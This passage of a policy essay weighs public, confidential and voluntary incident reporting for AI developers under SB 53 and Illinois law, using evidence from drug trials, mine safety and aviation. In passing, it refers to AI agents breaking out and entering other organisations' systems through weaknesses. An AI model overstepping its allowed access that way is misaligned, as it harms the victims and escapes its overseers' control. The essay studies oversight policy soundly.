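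Voluntary federal guidance could become binding through state law. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standard instead. Once it declares that choice, failing to meet the standard violates SB 53, even if the federal government treats the guidance as optional. Illinois has a similar rule, but its condition is harder to satisfy because the federal standard must also include independent audits.

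### Evidence from medicine, mining and cybersecurity

Other industries have had disclosure rules for long enough for researchers to study their effects. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with reviews by the FDA, the US drug regulator. Drug companies had registered the trials with the FDA, so the researchers could see which results had never reached a journal:

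| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published consistently with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | n/a | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. The published articles made the drugs look about a third more effective, on average, than the FDA's data did.

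This study measures selective reporting directly, which nobody has yet done for AI safety tests. It also shows that a regulator can have unfavourable results for years while the people who rely on the product remain misinformed. The comparison with AI is imperfect because no government has a complete register of developers' tests. The AI Office could detect some selective reporting by comparing the full model reports it receives with companies' public system cards, but it would miss any test left out of both.

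Registration can also stop researchers from deciding which result matters after they have seen the data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large, publicly funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only two (8%) did. About half of the later trials found a benefit on some other outcome, and these might well have looked successful if the researchers could have chosen their main outcome after seeing the results.

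The drop is very large, but registration may not have caused all of it. Ordinary treatment for heart disease also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to show added benefit. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether changes in the use of placebos or in industry sponsorship could explain the trend, and found that neither did.

An AI developer has the same freedom when it runs many dangerous-capability evaluations and then decides which ones matter. It could give up that freedom by registering, before testing, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold and what scores would count. SB 53 comes closest to this by requiring frameworks to describe how developers define and assess their thresholds, but a framework can leave the final decision to a holistic judgement, as OpenAI's does. Registration would also be harder for AI than for drugs because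 testers often invent new ways of drawing out dangerous behaviour as they work. A developer would therefore need to be free to add tests later, provided it labelled them as additions.

The mining study is better evidence that disclosure can change conduct as well as information. A US law passed in 2010 required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file such reports. For example, if injuries had fallen by 20% in the first group and 7% in the second over the same period, the researchers would have attributed about 13 percentage points of the fall to the rule.

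The study found that the rule reduced injuries by 13% and safety citations by 11%, while labour productivity fell by about 0.9%. The drop in injuries could reflect underreporting by companies, but citations, which federal inspectors issue, also fell. The safety records were already on a government website, so the effect came from bringing them to the attention of investors, who had apparently paid less attention to them there.

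The mining result suggests that AI companies might become more careful if they had to report incidents prominently to people whose money they need. But injuries in mines are easy to count, and inspectors visited the mines. Nobody independent routinely inspects an AI developer's test logs, and a company could lower its incident count by looking less hard for incidents. The mining result therefore applies better to incidents that outsiders can detect than to those that only the developer could know about.

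Disclosure rules can also make disclosures longer but less informative. For example, *SEC's Cybersecurity Disclosure Guidance and Disclosed Cybersecurity Risk Factors* (Li, No and Wang, 2018) found that the presence of a cybersecurity warning predicted later breaches before the SEC issued its 2011 guidance, but not afterwards.

AI laws could easily have the same effect. A developer can address all ten topics that SB 53 requires in a framework without committing itself to much. It can also be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to replace "we will" with "we may". xAI made this kind of change in August 2025, but SB 53 was still a bill then, so the law cannot have been directly responsible. The law now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, which at least makes weakened promises easier to notice. Generic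 wording is less of a problem in incident reports, because a company has to state a date and describe what happened.

### Public, confidential or voluntary reporting

The best argument for mandatory public disclosure is that publicity about some of the 2026 incidents led OpenAI, Anthropic and independent investigators to find others. Confidential reports to a government would have done the same only if officials had told the right people. The antidepressant study shows what can happen when officials don't pass on what they know.

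Public disclosure also lets people judge whether officials responded properly. The main objection is that details can help attackers or expose a victim before it has repaired its systems. This justifies delaying the details, but rarely justifies keeping the incident itself secret permanently. A law could give developers a fixed period to help the victim fix the weakness, then require them to publish.

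Supporters of confidential reporting would reply that governments need the details most urgently during that period. A developer can confidentially tell an official exactly which weakness an agent used, even before it understands the cause, without its first guess being made public. Officials who receive reports from several developers can also spot patterns that no single company would see. California's legislature justified secrecy by saying that reports may contain "information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Confidential reports are also less likely to alarm customers or attract lawsuits, so companies have less reason to avoid making them.

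How well confidential reporting works depends heavily on the agency that receives the reports. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat in an Australian government inbox for almost 36 hours. Under SB 53, if California officials mishandled a report, the public might learn only that one more incident had occurred that year. Confidential reporting therefore needs some outside check, such as a legislative committee that can read the original reports. SB 53 allows officials to pass reports to the legislature but does not require them to.

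The case for voluntary reporting is that any mandatory scheme depends on companies finding their own problems, and heavier penalties for hiding problems may discourage them from looking, as the economic models predict. A government can instead make reporting less risky, for instance by promising not to use a prompt and honest report against the company.

Aviation has had a confidential reporting scheme since 1976. Pilots and others report errors and near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details before sharing what it has learned. In return, the regulator generally does not punish an accidental violation that the pilot reported within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI could collect reports of many of the minor breakouts that the state laws leave out. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily reported incidents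 that caused little harm, which suggests that companies would submit at least some reports.

A pilot who breaks a rule can usually expect a controller or colleague to notice, so a promise of leniency for reporting it is valuable. A developer, however, may be the only one that knows what its model did, so it has less to gain from reporting itself. Voluntary schemes have also been weakest for the most serious cases, since OpenAI's has no deadline for incidents that may require it to notify someone outside the company. Leniency is easiest to justify for near misses inside the developer's own systems. When a model has entered someone else's systems, the victim needs to know quickly to repair the damage, so any leniency should depend on the developer having told them promptly.
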